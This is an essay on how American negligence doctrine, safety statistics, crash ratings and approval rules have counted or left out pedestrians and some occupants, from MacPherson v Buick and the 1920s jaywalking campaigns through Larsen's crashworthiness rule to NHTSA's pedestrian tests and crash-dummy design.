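Judges can leave people out of a calculation before it starts, just as engineers can when they forget pedestrians. In an American negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm. A jury decides whether the maker was careless by weighing how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. But a judge decides first whether the maker had any duty at all. If the judge finds none, the suit ends before a jury can hear what a safer design would have cost, and the injured person's harm is given no weight.

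### MacPherson's wheel

Before 1916, an American manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to people it had a contract with (Commons, 1967, *Manufacturer's Liability for an "Uncrashworthy" Automobile*). Most drivers bought their cars from dealers, so they had no contract with the maker and could not sue it for carelessness.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals heard a suit by a driver who was thrown from his Buick when it suddenly collapsed. One wheel was made of defective wood, and its spokes had crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it, although there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer.

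In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Benjamin Cardozo, who later wrote the *Ultramares* opinion on indeterminate liability, objected that Buick's rule would protect only the dealer, the one person who almost certainly wouldn't use the car. He looked instead at whether the maker knew that danger was probable and that people other than the buyer would share it. By 1967, according to Commons, every American jurisdiction protected at least the final purchaser.

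Under the 1934 Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, manufacturers were liable to people other than the buyer if they should have expected those people to be near the product during its probable use. That could include pedestrians. But the harm had to come from using the product for the purpose it was made for. A judge could therefore accept that pedestrians were protected and still dismiss their claims by giving "use" a narrow meaning.

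### How pedestrians came to be blamed

Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, said on 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* that motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year by 1923, and that three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. About half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16.

At first, most city people blamed drivers. According to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), they saw the street as a public space open to anyone, including children at play, who didn't endanger or obstruct others. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour. Juries usually sided with pedestrians, and most judges defended their right to cross where they liked.

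In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. The proposal was a serious problem for people who sold cars, because speed was much of what made a car worth buying. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and the voters rejected it. Norton thinks the scare did more than anything else to persuade the industry that it had to change people's ideas about what streets were for.

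The word "jaywalker" was useful for this purpose. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. During local safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and volunteers held mock trials of pedestrians in the street. In one New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker.

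In January 1925, a new Los Angeles traffic code legally required downtown pedestrians to keep to the crosswalks and obey signals. A Studebaker sales manager was president of the commission behind the code. Miller McClintock, who wrote it, told the press that the old common-law rule of equal rights in the roadway had to give way to modern transportation. At first, police mostly enforced the pedestrian rule by blowing whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them. Other cities copied the code.

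The industry also shaped accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the papers. Before any forms came back, George Graham, who had proposed the scheme, said that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. The Chicago Motor Club bought newspaper space to claim that reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people.

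Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York City's traffic court, suspected in 1924 that much of this blame was a "smoke screen" to hide the industry's shortcomings. He also remarked that accident figures depended on the statistician's point of view. The new statistics still included dead pedestrians but listed their behaviour as the cause. An engineer who accepted this explanation would have had little reason to change the car.

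Norton's evidence shows what the industry was trying to do more clearly than how much its campaign changed public opinion. In five large newspapers, Norton found 124 uses of "jaywalker" and related words in 1924 alone, compared with 119 articles in all the years up to 1922. That is a sharp rise, but car ownership was growing too. Other historians, such as Scott Bottles, think that Americans simply preferred to drive. The Cincinnati vote fits either account, since the voters may have wanted fast cars or may have believed the advertisements.

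Attitudes to the victims changed. In the early 1920s, bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets. Norton says in an interview quoted by Legal History Blog (2012) that when a car kills a child today, people treat the death as a private loss for the family to grieve.

### A six-year-old and a parked Ford

On 30 June 1955, six-year-old Charles Hatch was walking along a California street with no sidewalk when he ran into the front of a parked Ford. A pointed ornament nearly ten inches long, mounted above the radiator, pierced his left eye, which he lost. His family sued Ford for designing the car that way. In 1958, a California appeal court ruled in *Hatch v. Ford Motor Company* that Ford had no duty to make a car "with which it was safe to collide".

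The judges relied on the *intended-use doctrine*, which limits a maker's duty to the use it built the product for. They said Ford had to make the car safe to drive and park. A parked car could hurt only someone who ran into it through their own actions or someone else's, and the judges did not think Ford had to anticipate that.

They also worried about where such a duty would end. If Charles had stumbled and cut his eye on a headlight, his family could have argued that Ford should have used safety glass. If he had hit a radio antenna, they could have argued that it should have been enclosed in the bodywork. Every injury of this kind would go to a jury. Jurors would become "the arbiters of the design of automobiles" and would set the standard after the accident, when the car was already on the road.

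The worry about holding car makers to rules that didn't exist when they designed a car is reasonable, but it is weaker for ornaments than for headlights. Since 1939, California's legislature had banned the sale of new cars with a radiator ornament that stuck out beyond the grille, so Ford had a written standard to follow years before the accident.

The family relied on this law too, but the judges rejected the argument, mainly because they thought the legislature had meant to protect people whom a moving car might strike, not people who walked into a parked one. On that reading, the law would have protected a pedestrian stabbed by the ornament when the car rolled forward, but it didn't protect Charles, because he was the one who moved. The judges also gave a separate reason for rejecting the claim, which was that the family hadn't described an ornament of exactly the banned kind.

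The judges said they weren't deciding whether a maker must reduce the injuries its cars cause when people drive them carelessly. Later courts often overlooked this limit.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a similar accident in *Kahn v. Chrysler Corporation* (1963). Seven-year-old David Kahn had ridden his bicycle into the back of a parked 1957 Dodge in Houston and hit his temple on one of its tail fins. His family said the fins were long and sharp. The judge followed *Hatch* and ruled that Chrysler did not have to anticipate every way someone might get hurt by falling against a car.

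Both courts ended the suits without a trial, so the parties never had to produce evidence on how often children ran into parked cars, how badly the fins and ornaments hurt them, or what a blunter shape would have cost.

### The same argument used against occupants

In 1964, a car hit the side of a Chevrolet station wagon at an intersection and killed the station wagon's driver. The Chevrolet had an X-shaped frame, with no steel rails along the sides of the body. The driver's estate sued General Motors, arguing that a frame around the perimeter, which some other cars had, would have protected him better.

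General Motors answered that it didn't have to design a car to be "bludgeoned by outside forces". Its brief cited *Hatch* and *Kahn* in support, according to *Automobile Crashworthiness* (Hoenig and Werber, 1971). Courts had dismissed the children's claims in those cases because running into a parked car was not part of a car's intended use, and the company applied the same reasoning to a man who was driving.

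In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the maker can foresee them. The court reasoned that General Motors also knew some of its cars would end up in lakes and rivers, but nobody expected the company to fit them with pontoons. The judges thought it might be desirable to require cars in which people could collide safely, but said this was a job for the legislature.

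Other courts extended the ruling. They found that car makers had no duty to prevent a Corvair from bursting into flames in a collision, or, in another case, to prevent a car from breaking in two. The victims in such cases had bought the car or were riding in it, so occupants had no more protection in a crash than pedestrians did.

The Seventh Circuit also applied *Evans* against people in other vehicles. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), Philip Schemel sued after a Chevrolet Impala hit the car he was in from behind at about 115 miles an hour. He said General Motors had no good reason to build a car that could go so fast and should not have advertised its speed. The majority said the company did not have to guard against "grossly careless misuse" by reckless drivers, and that speeding was an obvious danger.

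Roger Kiley, who had also dissented in *Evans*, thought this was a much worse use of the doctrine. Schemel was an "innocent bystander" who hadn't bought or driven the Impala. The car's speed was also deliberate, since General Motors said it had built in "reserve power" for overtaking and to reduce strain on the engine. Kiley thought a jury should weigh these benefits against the deaths that speeding caused. The jury could also ask whether the company should have fitted a governor, as the petitioners in Cincinnati had wanted 44 years earlier.

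Schemel might well have lost even if his case had reached a jury. The Impala's driver was obviously to blame, and his insurer had already paid. Jurors who drove might also have wanted reserve power in their own cars. But the jury would have had to consider Schemel's injuries before rejecting his claim.

### Collisions as part of driving

The decision that made occupants' injuries count again concerned a steering column. Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair. The car's solid steering shaft ran from just ahead of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors again denied any duty to make a car safer for its occupants in a crash.

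In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a maker only had to make a car safe for its intended use, but thought General Motors had defined that use unrealistically. The court reasoned that people drive close to other vehicles at dangerous speeds, so collisions are "a frequent and inevitable contingency of normal automobile use". The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. Cars end up in lakes far less often, so the estimate also answers the argument that makers need not design cars for collisions any more than they need to fit them with pontoons.

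The judges did not require a car that could survive any crash. A Michigan court later made the same point in *Rutherford v. Chrysler Motors* by distinguishing a "crash-proof" car, which no maker has to build, from a "crashworthy" one. *Crashworthiness* is how well a vehicle limits injury in a collision, whatever caused the collision.

Under *Larsen*, the maker pays only for the injuries that its careless design added. Suppose a driver loses $100,000 in a crash but would have lost only $20,000 if the steering column had been reasonably designed. The maker owes $80,000. This calculation requires a counterfactual comparison, like those discussed earlier, with the same crash in a better-designed car. General Motors objected that it was hard to divide the injuries this way. The judges replied that juries regularly made similar divisions, and that difficulty was no reason to leave the injured person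 with nothing.

The opinion is much less definite about people outside the car. It mostly describes a duty to "the user", though at one point it adds "and perhaps others injured as an incident of that use". Larsen was a driver, so the judges did not need to decide whether the duty covered those others. A car maker could easily read the decision as protecting only users.

### The public in the 1966 Act

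Congress had already defined safety more broadly in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. As the Eighth Circuit summarises it, the Act defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public from the unreasonable risk that a vehicle's design, construction or performance will cause an accident, and from the unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens anyway. The definition therefore covers injuries in a collision, whatever caused the collision, and "the public" includes pedestrians.

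General Motors argued that any standards should come from this Act, not from the courts. The judges pointed to a clause in which Congress had said that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

Congress adopted the broad definition but left the Secretary of Commerce to set the standards car makers had to meet, so the protection pedestrians received depended on which standards officials chose to write. Even people who supported the Act tended to think of it as a law for passengers. Kiley, who dissented in favor of Schemel, a third party, quoted a description of the Act's purpose as protecting "passengers from unreasonable risk of harm in automobile collisions".

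In a later law on consumer information, Congress defined crashworthiness more narrowly, as the protection that a passenger vehicle gives "its passengers" against injury or death (quoted in Haase, 1975, *Automobile Crashworthiness*). By this definition, a car could be crashworthy even if it had a spike on its bonnet that endangered pedestrians.

### Hoenig and Werber's case against crashworthiness

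Some lawyers thought *Larsen* was a mistake. Michael Hoenig and Stephen Werber called crashworthiness "an untenable doctrine" and suspected that plaintiffs' lawyers were promoting it to earn more fees. In their example of a typical claim, an eleven-year-old van with working brakes, steering and lights ran into the back of a flatbed truck at about 50 miles an hour. They thought it absurd to call the van defective for protecting its occupants badly in such a crash.

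They relied partly on the number of courts that agreed with them, including many whose decisions had never been published. Haase compares this to settling a difficult question in a law class by vote. The argument was also risky because judges could change sides. New York's highest court adopted *Larsen* in 1973. In Maryland, an appeal court rejected *Larsen* in 1974, but the state's highest court accepted it three months later.

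Hoenig and Werber's argument about expertise is more persuasive. They thought legislatures and agencies should decide technical questions of design, because agencies can study many crashes and set a standard before the cars are built. Haase describes a similar argument by the law professor James Henderson, who thought that the parts of a deliberate design choice depend on one another too closely for a court to judge them well. Juries see one victim at a time, so they can miss a risk transfer. For example, a jury that hears only from a man hurt in a side impact may favour a stiff, heavy frame and never hear from the people the heavier car would hit.

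But juries already judge the work of doctors and other experts. Deferring to the legislature also doesn't help an injured person if the legislature has set no standard, and in *Hatch* the family lost even though the legislature had set one.

Hoenig and Werber also praised a Wisconsin decision about a small Volkswagen. The judge said the buyer must have known that he would probably fare worse in a head-on collision with something heavier. This version of the argument from consent has some force for a buyer who chose a cheap, light car, but less for the buyer's passenger and none for a pedestrian, who didn't choose the car.

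The last objection was that crashworthiness would turn car makers into insurers who had to pay for every injury. Under *Larsen*, however, an injured person still has to prove careless design and can recover only for the injury the design added. Juries might apply these limits loosely out of sympathy for the victim, but judges can overturn an unreasonable verdict, so they don't need to bar every claim in advance.

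### Bystanders after *Larsen*

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car had swerved into oncoming traffic, allegedly because of a defective drive shaft. The Supreme Court of California held that people in the car it hit could sue the maker under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The judges thought that bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker.

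*Elmore* concerned a defect that caused the collision, so it didn't settle whether makers had to consider the injuries a properly working car does to people it hits. *Passwaters v. General Motors* (1972) addressed that question more directly. Metal blades that stuck out from a car's hubcaps and spun with the wheels had injured a motorcycle passenger. According to Streetsblog SF's *Bringing Auto Safety Standards Into the 21st Century*, the court held that makers must avoid designs that foreseeably cause or aggravate serious injury to "users of the highway", and it mentioned pedestrians and cyclists as well as motorcyclists.

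A year later, the Sixth Circuit heard a case very like *Hatch*, *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* (1973). Tammy Green, aged 11, was playing ball in a parking lot and ran past a parked Volkswagen bus. Her finger caught in an air vent, and a sharp edge inside cut it off. The trial judge dismissed the suit because she had "used" the bus in a way Volkswagen hadn't intended.

It is odd to describe running past a parked bus as using it. Two of the three appeal judges instead thought Volkswagen could have foreseen that people would park its buses where children were playing, and that a jury should decide whether the vent was defective. Michigan, whose law applied, already allowed bystanders to sue over defective products. The third judge dissented, citing *Hatch*, *Kahn* and *Evans*. He noted that the bus was 16 years old and legally parked, and said that a maker does not insure everyone who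 comes into contact with its cars.

The Illinois Supreme Court reached the opposite result the same year. Kathryn Mieher had died when her car hit the back corner of a truck that was turning right. The truck had no rear bumper or shield, so her car slid underneath and the truck's bed came through her windshield. Her family sued the truck's maker, relying on *Larsen*. The court dismissed the claim. It said *Larsen* was about making a vehicle safe to ride in, whereas the family wanted one that was safe to collide with.

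They gave a serious reason for not relying on foreseeability alone: almost anything looks foreseeable after it has happened, so a court needs some other way to limit the duty. But their description of the accident as "highly extraordinary" is hard to accept, because even Hoenig and Werber, who were defending the makers, had used a vehicle running into the back of a truck as their typical case.

Distinguishing between a vehicle's occupants and the people who collide with it also has awkward results. Mieher was an occupant of her own car but a third party to the truck. Under *Larsen*, her car's maker might have owed her some protection from the crash, but it could do little about the height of the truck's bed. The truck's maker could have added a bumper, but the court found that it had no duty to do so.

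| Case | Who was hurt, and how | Could the claim against the maker go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| *Hatch* (1958) | Child who ran into a parked car's ornament | No |
| *Kahn* (1963) | Child who cycled into a parked car's fin | No |
| *Evans* (1966) | Driver hit from the side | No |
| *Schemel* (1967) | Person in a car hit by a speeding Chevrolet | No |
| *Larsen* (1968) | Driver struck by his own steering column | Yes |
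| *Elmore* (1969) | People hit by a car with an allegedly broken part | Yes |
| *Passwaters* (1972) | Motorcycle passenger cut by a hubcap | Yes |
| *Green* (1973) | Child who caught her finger in a parked bus | Yes |
| *Mieher* (1973) | Driver whose car slid under a truck | No |

These courts applied the laws of different states, so the table doesn't show a single rule changing over time. A court could still apply the intended-use doctrine against a car's owner after rejecting it for crashes. Later in 1968, the Eighth Circuit heard the case of a man who had injured his eye on the sharp edge of his own car's vent window. A jury had awarded him $40,000, but the court, which included two of the three *Larsen* judges, cited *Hatch* and ruled for Chrysler.

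### Fins, ornaments and Wakeland's test

By the 1970s, most people who died on American roads were inside vehicles. *The Automobile Manufacturer's Liability to Pedestrians for Exterior Design*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that traffic accidents killed 54,700 people in 1971, including 10,600 pedestrians and 850 cyclists. About 150,000 more pedestrians were injured. Pedestrians made up about a fifth of the deaths, down from about three-quarters in 1923.

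The number of pedestrians killed had fallen much less than their share of deaths, from about 13,000 in 1923, three-quarters of the total, to 10,600 in 1971. Their share fell mainly because many more people were dying in cars. An engineer with a limited budget could reasonably have started with occupants, but 10,600 deaths a year would still have been a large loss to leave out.

The note proposed extending crashworthiness to the outside of the car. It used "pedestrian" as shorthand for everyone a car's exterior might injure, including cyclists, motorcyclists and sometimes the occupants of other vehicles.

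In his newspaper column *Protecting Pedestrians from Sharp Edged Vehicles*, the car safety campaigner Ralph Nader (1977) describes a nine-year-old girl who rode her bicycle into a parked car near Washington and died when its tail fin impaled her. He also describes a 17-year-old hit by a Pontiac travelling at about 30 miles an hour. The cut in his thigh exactly matched a pointed piece of metal above the headlight.

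Nader argued that these shapes served only style and that banning them could make cars cheaper. If so, they are an unusually easy case for any acceptance criterion, because removing a tail fin would make no group less safe. Extra weight, by contrast, protects a car's occupants but endangers other people. Nader's examples don't show how many lives a ban would have saved. Streetsblog SF says that pedestrians hit by vehicles most often die because their heads strike the engine through the hood, which can happen with a smooth car as well as a sharp one.

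Henry Wakeland, a former engineer at American Motors, had suggested a test for such designs in the early 1960s. He called it the Automobile Stylists Keel-Hauling Test, after a naval punishment. Assistants would tie ropes to the wrists of the stylist, dressed in light summer clothes, and slowly drag him across the car's surface. He could stop at any time to correct the design. Wakeland was at least partly joking, but his test would have exposed the stylist to the danger that the car's shape posed to others.

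According to Nader, pedestrians and others outside the car had lost most of their lawsuits over exterior design. He saw a breakthrough in November 1976, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Ford. A 1968 Mercury had struck a motorcyclist, and a pointed piece of metal behind its turn signal had badly injured his leg. The jury had awarded him $300,000, including $250,000 from Ford.

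Regulators moved more slowly. William Haddon, the federal official in charge of car safety, proposed a standard for protecting pedestrians in December 1967. Nader writes that Henry Ford II ridiculed Haddon when he raised the subject on a visit to Ford the next year. More than nine years after the proposal, the government still hadn't issued the standard. The only rule it had made by then for people outside the car was a 1972 ban on wheel nuts, wheel discs and hubcaps that endangered pedestrians and cyclists.

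## Pedestrians and occupants in statistics, ratings and approval rules

Officials also decide whose injuries count when they collect accident statistics, rate cars for buyers and approve models for sale. If they leave someone out, nobody loses a lawsuit, so the omission can go unchallenged for decades.

### Deaths in driveways

The main American record of road deaths, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, covers crashes on public roads, so it didn't include a child killed by a car reversing in the family's driveway. According to Safe Kids Worldwide's *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act Supports Realistic Strategies* (2008), more than 10% of child deaths involving motor vehicles happened away from public roads. An engineer who listed pedestrians among the people to protect could still underestimate the danger of reversing, because the records missed many of the accidents.

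Two-year-old Cameron Gulbransen died on Long Island when he wandered behind the SUV his father was backing into their driveway (Vote Smart, *Clinton and Dingell Hail Final Passage of Kids and Cars Safety Legislation*). His parents and other bereaved families campaigned for a law, which led to U.S. Congress' *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* (2008). The Act ordered the Department of Transportation to widen drivers' view behind the car and named small children and disabled people as particular concerns. It also required a federal database of injuries and deaths outside traffic. Until then, the only such database belonged to a private charity, KidsAndCars.org (Safe Ride News, 2008).

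NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the rule that followed the Act, estimates that reversing vehicles killed 267 people a year and injured 15,000. Cars and other light vehicles caused 210 of the deaths. Children under five made up 31% of the dead, and people aged 70 or over another 26%. For these estimates, NHTSA combined its traffic records with separate surveillance of accidents off public roads.

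NHTSA tested mirrors, sensors and cameras. Drivers who had only a warning sound mostly ignored it, or paused briefly and kept reversing. Extra mirrors showed an image that was too small and distorted. The rule therefore requires an image of a zone 10 feet by 20 feet behind the car, within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. It applied to all new light vehicles from May 2018, ten years after the Act.

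NHTSA expected cameras to prevent 28 to 33% of the deaths, which would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every car had one, in about 2054. But it expected makers to fit cameras to 73% of new cars by 2018 even without the rule, so it credited the rule with only the remaining 27%. That came to 13 to 15 lives saved and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries prevented a year. A full system cost $132 to $142 per car, or about $44 if the car already had a screen. The total cost was $546 to $620 million a year, against benefits of $265 to $396 million.

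These figures depend on how many new cars would have had cameras without the Act and the rule. Makers may have fitted cameras early because they knew a rule was coming, and NHTSA admitted that it couldn't tell to what extent this had happened. If only 59% of new cars would have had cameras anyway, the benefits rise to between $398 million and $595 million, and the costs rise to at least $827 million. The costs exceed the benefits on either assumption.

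Ford had used a similar result to argue against a fuel-system rule, though in Ford's analysis the costs were a larger multiple of the benefits. Congress had already ordered the change, so NHTSA couldn't reject the cameras on this ground. The agency also pointed to losses it hadn't priced, such as the grief of a parent who has run over their own child. Still, the rule cost between $15.9 and $26.3 million for each life saved, with injuries converted into equivalent lives. Someone who cares only about total deaths could reasonably have spent the money on other dangers to pedestrians.

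### What the stars measure

The federal government has rated cars for buyers since 1978. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the star ratings are based on frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover risk. All three concern people inside the car. NHTSA gives separate check marks for driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, also scores how well a car protects pedestrians and cyclists. In 2025 it used four categories: adult occupants, child occupants, other road users, and driver-assistance technology. A car needed a minimum score in each to earn five stars, so better airbags couldn't make up for a very dangerous front end. Euro NCAP also deducts points for danger to the occupants of other cars, but a heavy Audi that lost points for this still earned five stars (Euro NCAP, 2025).

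The Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup with a stainless-steel body, earned five stars overall from NHTSA in tests that did not measure what the truck would do to a pedestrian. Mulach, in *Tesla Cybertruck gets top safety rating, but there's a catch*, reports that it earned five stars for protecting the driver in the frontal test and four for protecting the front passenger. It also earned five stars in the side tests and four for rollover resistance, with an estimated 12.4% risk of rolling over.

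The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, does consider pedestrians. In September 2025, IIHS (2025) rated the Cybertruck good at preventing pedestrian crashes but poor for headlights, because its low beams caused too much glare. By December the truck had better headlights and had won the institute's highest award, Top Safety Pick+. WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* also lists it among the 2026 winners. The award's only pedestrian requirement is a test of whether the vehicle brakes in time, so the hardness of its panels does not affect the result.

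European rules also cover what happens if the truck doesn't stop. Carscoops' *Cybertruck Finally Earns Top Safety Badge, But That Won't Fly In Europe* argues that the truck's stiff, angular panels conflict with European requirements for fronts that give way when they hit someone. That argument is a judgement based on the truck's shape and materials, since Mulach points out that Euro NCAP is unlikely to test a vehicle that isn't on sale in Europe. The manager of Tesla's German factory has said he doesn't expect many Cybertrucks on European roads.

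| Assessment | Protects occupants in a crash | Avoids hitting a pedestrian | Limits injury to a pedestrian it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's stars | Yes | No | No |
| NHTSA's separate pass marks | No | Yes | Yes, from model year 2027 |
| IIHS's Top Safety Pick+ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Euro NCAP's stars | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) introduced pass marks for pedestrian injury and adopted most of Euro NCAP's test methods, which simulate a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h. NHTSA planned to start with model year 2026. The carmakers' association, Auto Innovators, asked for at least a year's delay because NHTSA hadn't published its test procedures and carmakers needed time to redesign cars and buy equipment. It also complained that a simple pass or fail wouldn't reward gradual improvements.

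NHTSA agreed to a one-year delay but defended the pass marks. When it began giving marks for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had systems that met its criteria, rising to 92% by 2023. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway as the technology became cheaper. Softer bonnets may spread more slowly than warning systems, which protect the buyer, because buyers would be paying mainly to protect other people.

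The first results came out on 18 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 makers met the criteria. In the tests, model heads strike the bonnet and windscreen area, a model upper leg strikes the bonnet's front edge, and a model whole leg strikes the bumper (Abraham, 2026, *Automakers Are Facing A New Kind Of Federal Safety Test*). A box on the car's ratings page shows "passed", "failed", "pending" or "not submitted". The star rating still comes from the occupant tests, so a car can fail the pedestrian tests and keep five stars.

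### Stopping in time and hitting softly

Automatic braking makes a car less likely to hit a pedestrian, while a softer front makes the injury less severe if it does. A car can be good at avoiding pedestrians but bad at limiting their injuries, or the reverse.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2022) compared police-reported U.S. crashes of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians and found that the system cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by about 27%. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the crashes these systems prevent may be less deadly than average.

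Separate evidence supports softer fronts. Claus Pastor of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (2013) compared pedestrian injuries in German police records with the Euro NCAP pedestrian scores of the cars involved. A pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points had a 0.37% chance of dying, about 35% lower than the 0.58% chance for a car with 5 points. The chance of a serious injury was also lower, at 22.9% compared with 27.4%.

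Johan Strandroth and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in Sweden, where pedestrians hit by cars with medium scores had a lower risk of permanent impairment than those hit by cars with low scores. They had too few crashes to study cars with high scores, and found no significant benefit on roads with limits above 50 km/h. In both countries, cars with better scores may also have had better brakes or more careful drivers, so the bonnet may not explain all of the difference.

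Suppose a fleet of cars kills 100 pedestrians a year. Braking that prevents 27% of collisions would reduce that to 73, if those collisions are as deadly as the rest. A softer front that cuts the risk of death by 35% would reduce it to 65. Together they would reduce it to about 47, if the two effects are independent. These figures are rough because the studies come from different countries, but a car that brakes well can still benefit from a softer front.

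In May 2024, NHTSA required new light vehicles to brake automatically for cars and pedestrians from September 2029, though regulators may now move that deadline. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives the agency's estimate of at least 360 lives saved a year, which includes people in cars. Auto Innovators sued, and its president said the rule would make cars more expensive, frustrate drivers and do little for pedestrians.

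CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. The agency's tests of 2025 models had shown that systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would have to stop selling them. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The makers' difficulty seems real, but Cicchino found existing systems least useful in the dark, so a delay would postpone the improvement that pedestrians most need.

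### Which occupants the dummies represent

Test programmes meant to protect occupants can still leave out some of them. The standard crash dummy represents a man of average size, about 175 cm tall and weighing 78 kg. The small female dummy in American tests is about 150 cm tall and weighs 49 kg, smaller than roughly 95% of American women. Its designers largely scaled it down from the male dummy, although women's bodies differ from men's in more than size.

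Since model year 2011, NHTSA's frontal star test has used a male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy in the front passenger's seat. The Cybertruck's four stars for the front passenger therefore apply to a small woman. The test didn't measure how she would fare as the driver, when she would sit closer to the steering wheel.

NHTSA researchers have compared men's and women's risk of death using fatal crashes in which two people sat in the front of the same car, so both went through the same impact. Eun Young Noh and colleagues (2022) estimated that women's risk was about 18% higher than men's in car models up to 2009, but only 6% higher in those from 2010 to 2020. In the newest of these, from 2015 onwards, the gap was about 3%. The estimates for newer cars are uncertain because fewer people have died in them.

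Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia (2019) found that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in frontal crashes, after accounting for crash severity, vehicle age, and the occupant's age, height and weight. Matthew Brumbelow and Jessica Jermakian of IIHS (2021) found that some of the gap arose because women tended to drive smaller cars and men were more often in the striking car. In similar crashes, the gap in serious injuries was much smaller, but women were still about twice as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, and leg injuries remained a particular problem.

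An analyst who counts only deaths could therefore conclude that makers have nearly closed the gap, while one who counts broken legs could not.

In November 2025, the Department of Transportation presented the design of THOR-05F, a new dummy that is based on female anatomy and has many more sensors than the old one. NHTSA has to add the dummy to federal regulations before using it in the star ratings. The new dummy also represents a small woman, so tests with it won't directly show how a woman of average size would fare. A Swedish team led by Astrid Linder presented a dummy of average female size in 2022, mainly for studying neck injuries in rear-end collisions.

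IIHS's moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph, also did not measure injury risk to people in the back seat until the institute added a rear dummy in 2022. In the 2025 results, the electric Ford F-150 Lightning protected its driver well, and the old test would have shown buyers only that result. The truck earned a poor rating because the rear dummy showed a high risk of injury to the chest and to the head or neck, and its lap belt slid from the pelvis onto the abdomen.

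### Pedestrian protection as a condition of sale

A rating informs buyers, but an approval rule can keep a car off the market. In Europe, makers submit vehicles for approval before selling them, whereas American makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

Ward, in *President Trump Dumbs Down on Pedestrian Safety*, describes how the two systems diverged. Ward is a former head of Global NCAP, an international car-safety organisation, and campaigns for pedestrian standards. The EU has applied such standards since 2005, and the United Nations followed in 2008 with a regulation that any country could adopt. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain also have pedestrian standards. American officials helped write the UN regulation, but the United States never adopted it.

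In the UN head test, a laboratory fires a model head at the bonnet at 35 km/h, with one size for a child and another for an adult. Sensors record how sharply the head slows down, and the engineers calculate the *head injury criterion*, or HIC. If the head slows at a constant rate, the formula is:

HIC = t × a<sup>2.5</sup>

Here t is the time the head takes to stop, in seconds, and a is its deceleration in multiples of gravity. Deceleration varies in real impacts, so engineers use the average over whichever interval gives the highest result. The limit is 1,000 over most of the test area and 1,700 over the rest.

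The result depends heavily on how far the bonnet can give way. If the head stops evenly over 5 cm, it slows at about 96 times gravity for 0.0103 seconds, and the HIC is about 940, which passes. If the engine block stops it after 3 cm, the deceleration is about 161 times gravity and the HIC is about 2,000, which fails both limits. Makers can therefore leave more space above the engine or fit a bonnet that pops up when it detects a pedestrian.

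Ward says that a car bonnet fails foreign impact tests if it doesn't dent. He was replying to President Trump's complaint that foreign testers drop a bowling ball on American cars and reject them if it leaves a dent.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), NHTSA proposed adopting the UN approach. The standard would cover passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, including the pickups and large SUVs that made up nearly a quarter of American sales in 2020. Consumer Reports supported it. NHTSA extended the comment period but doesn't seem to have issued a final standard.

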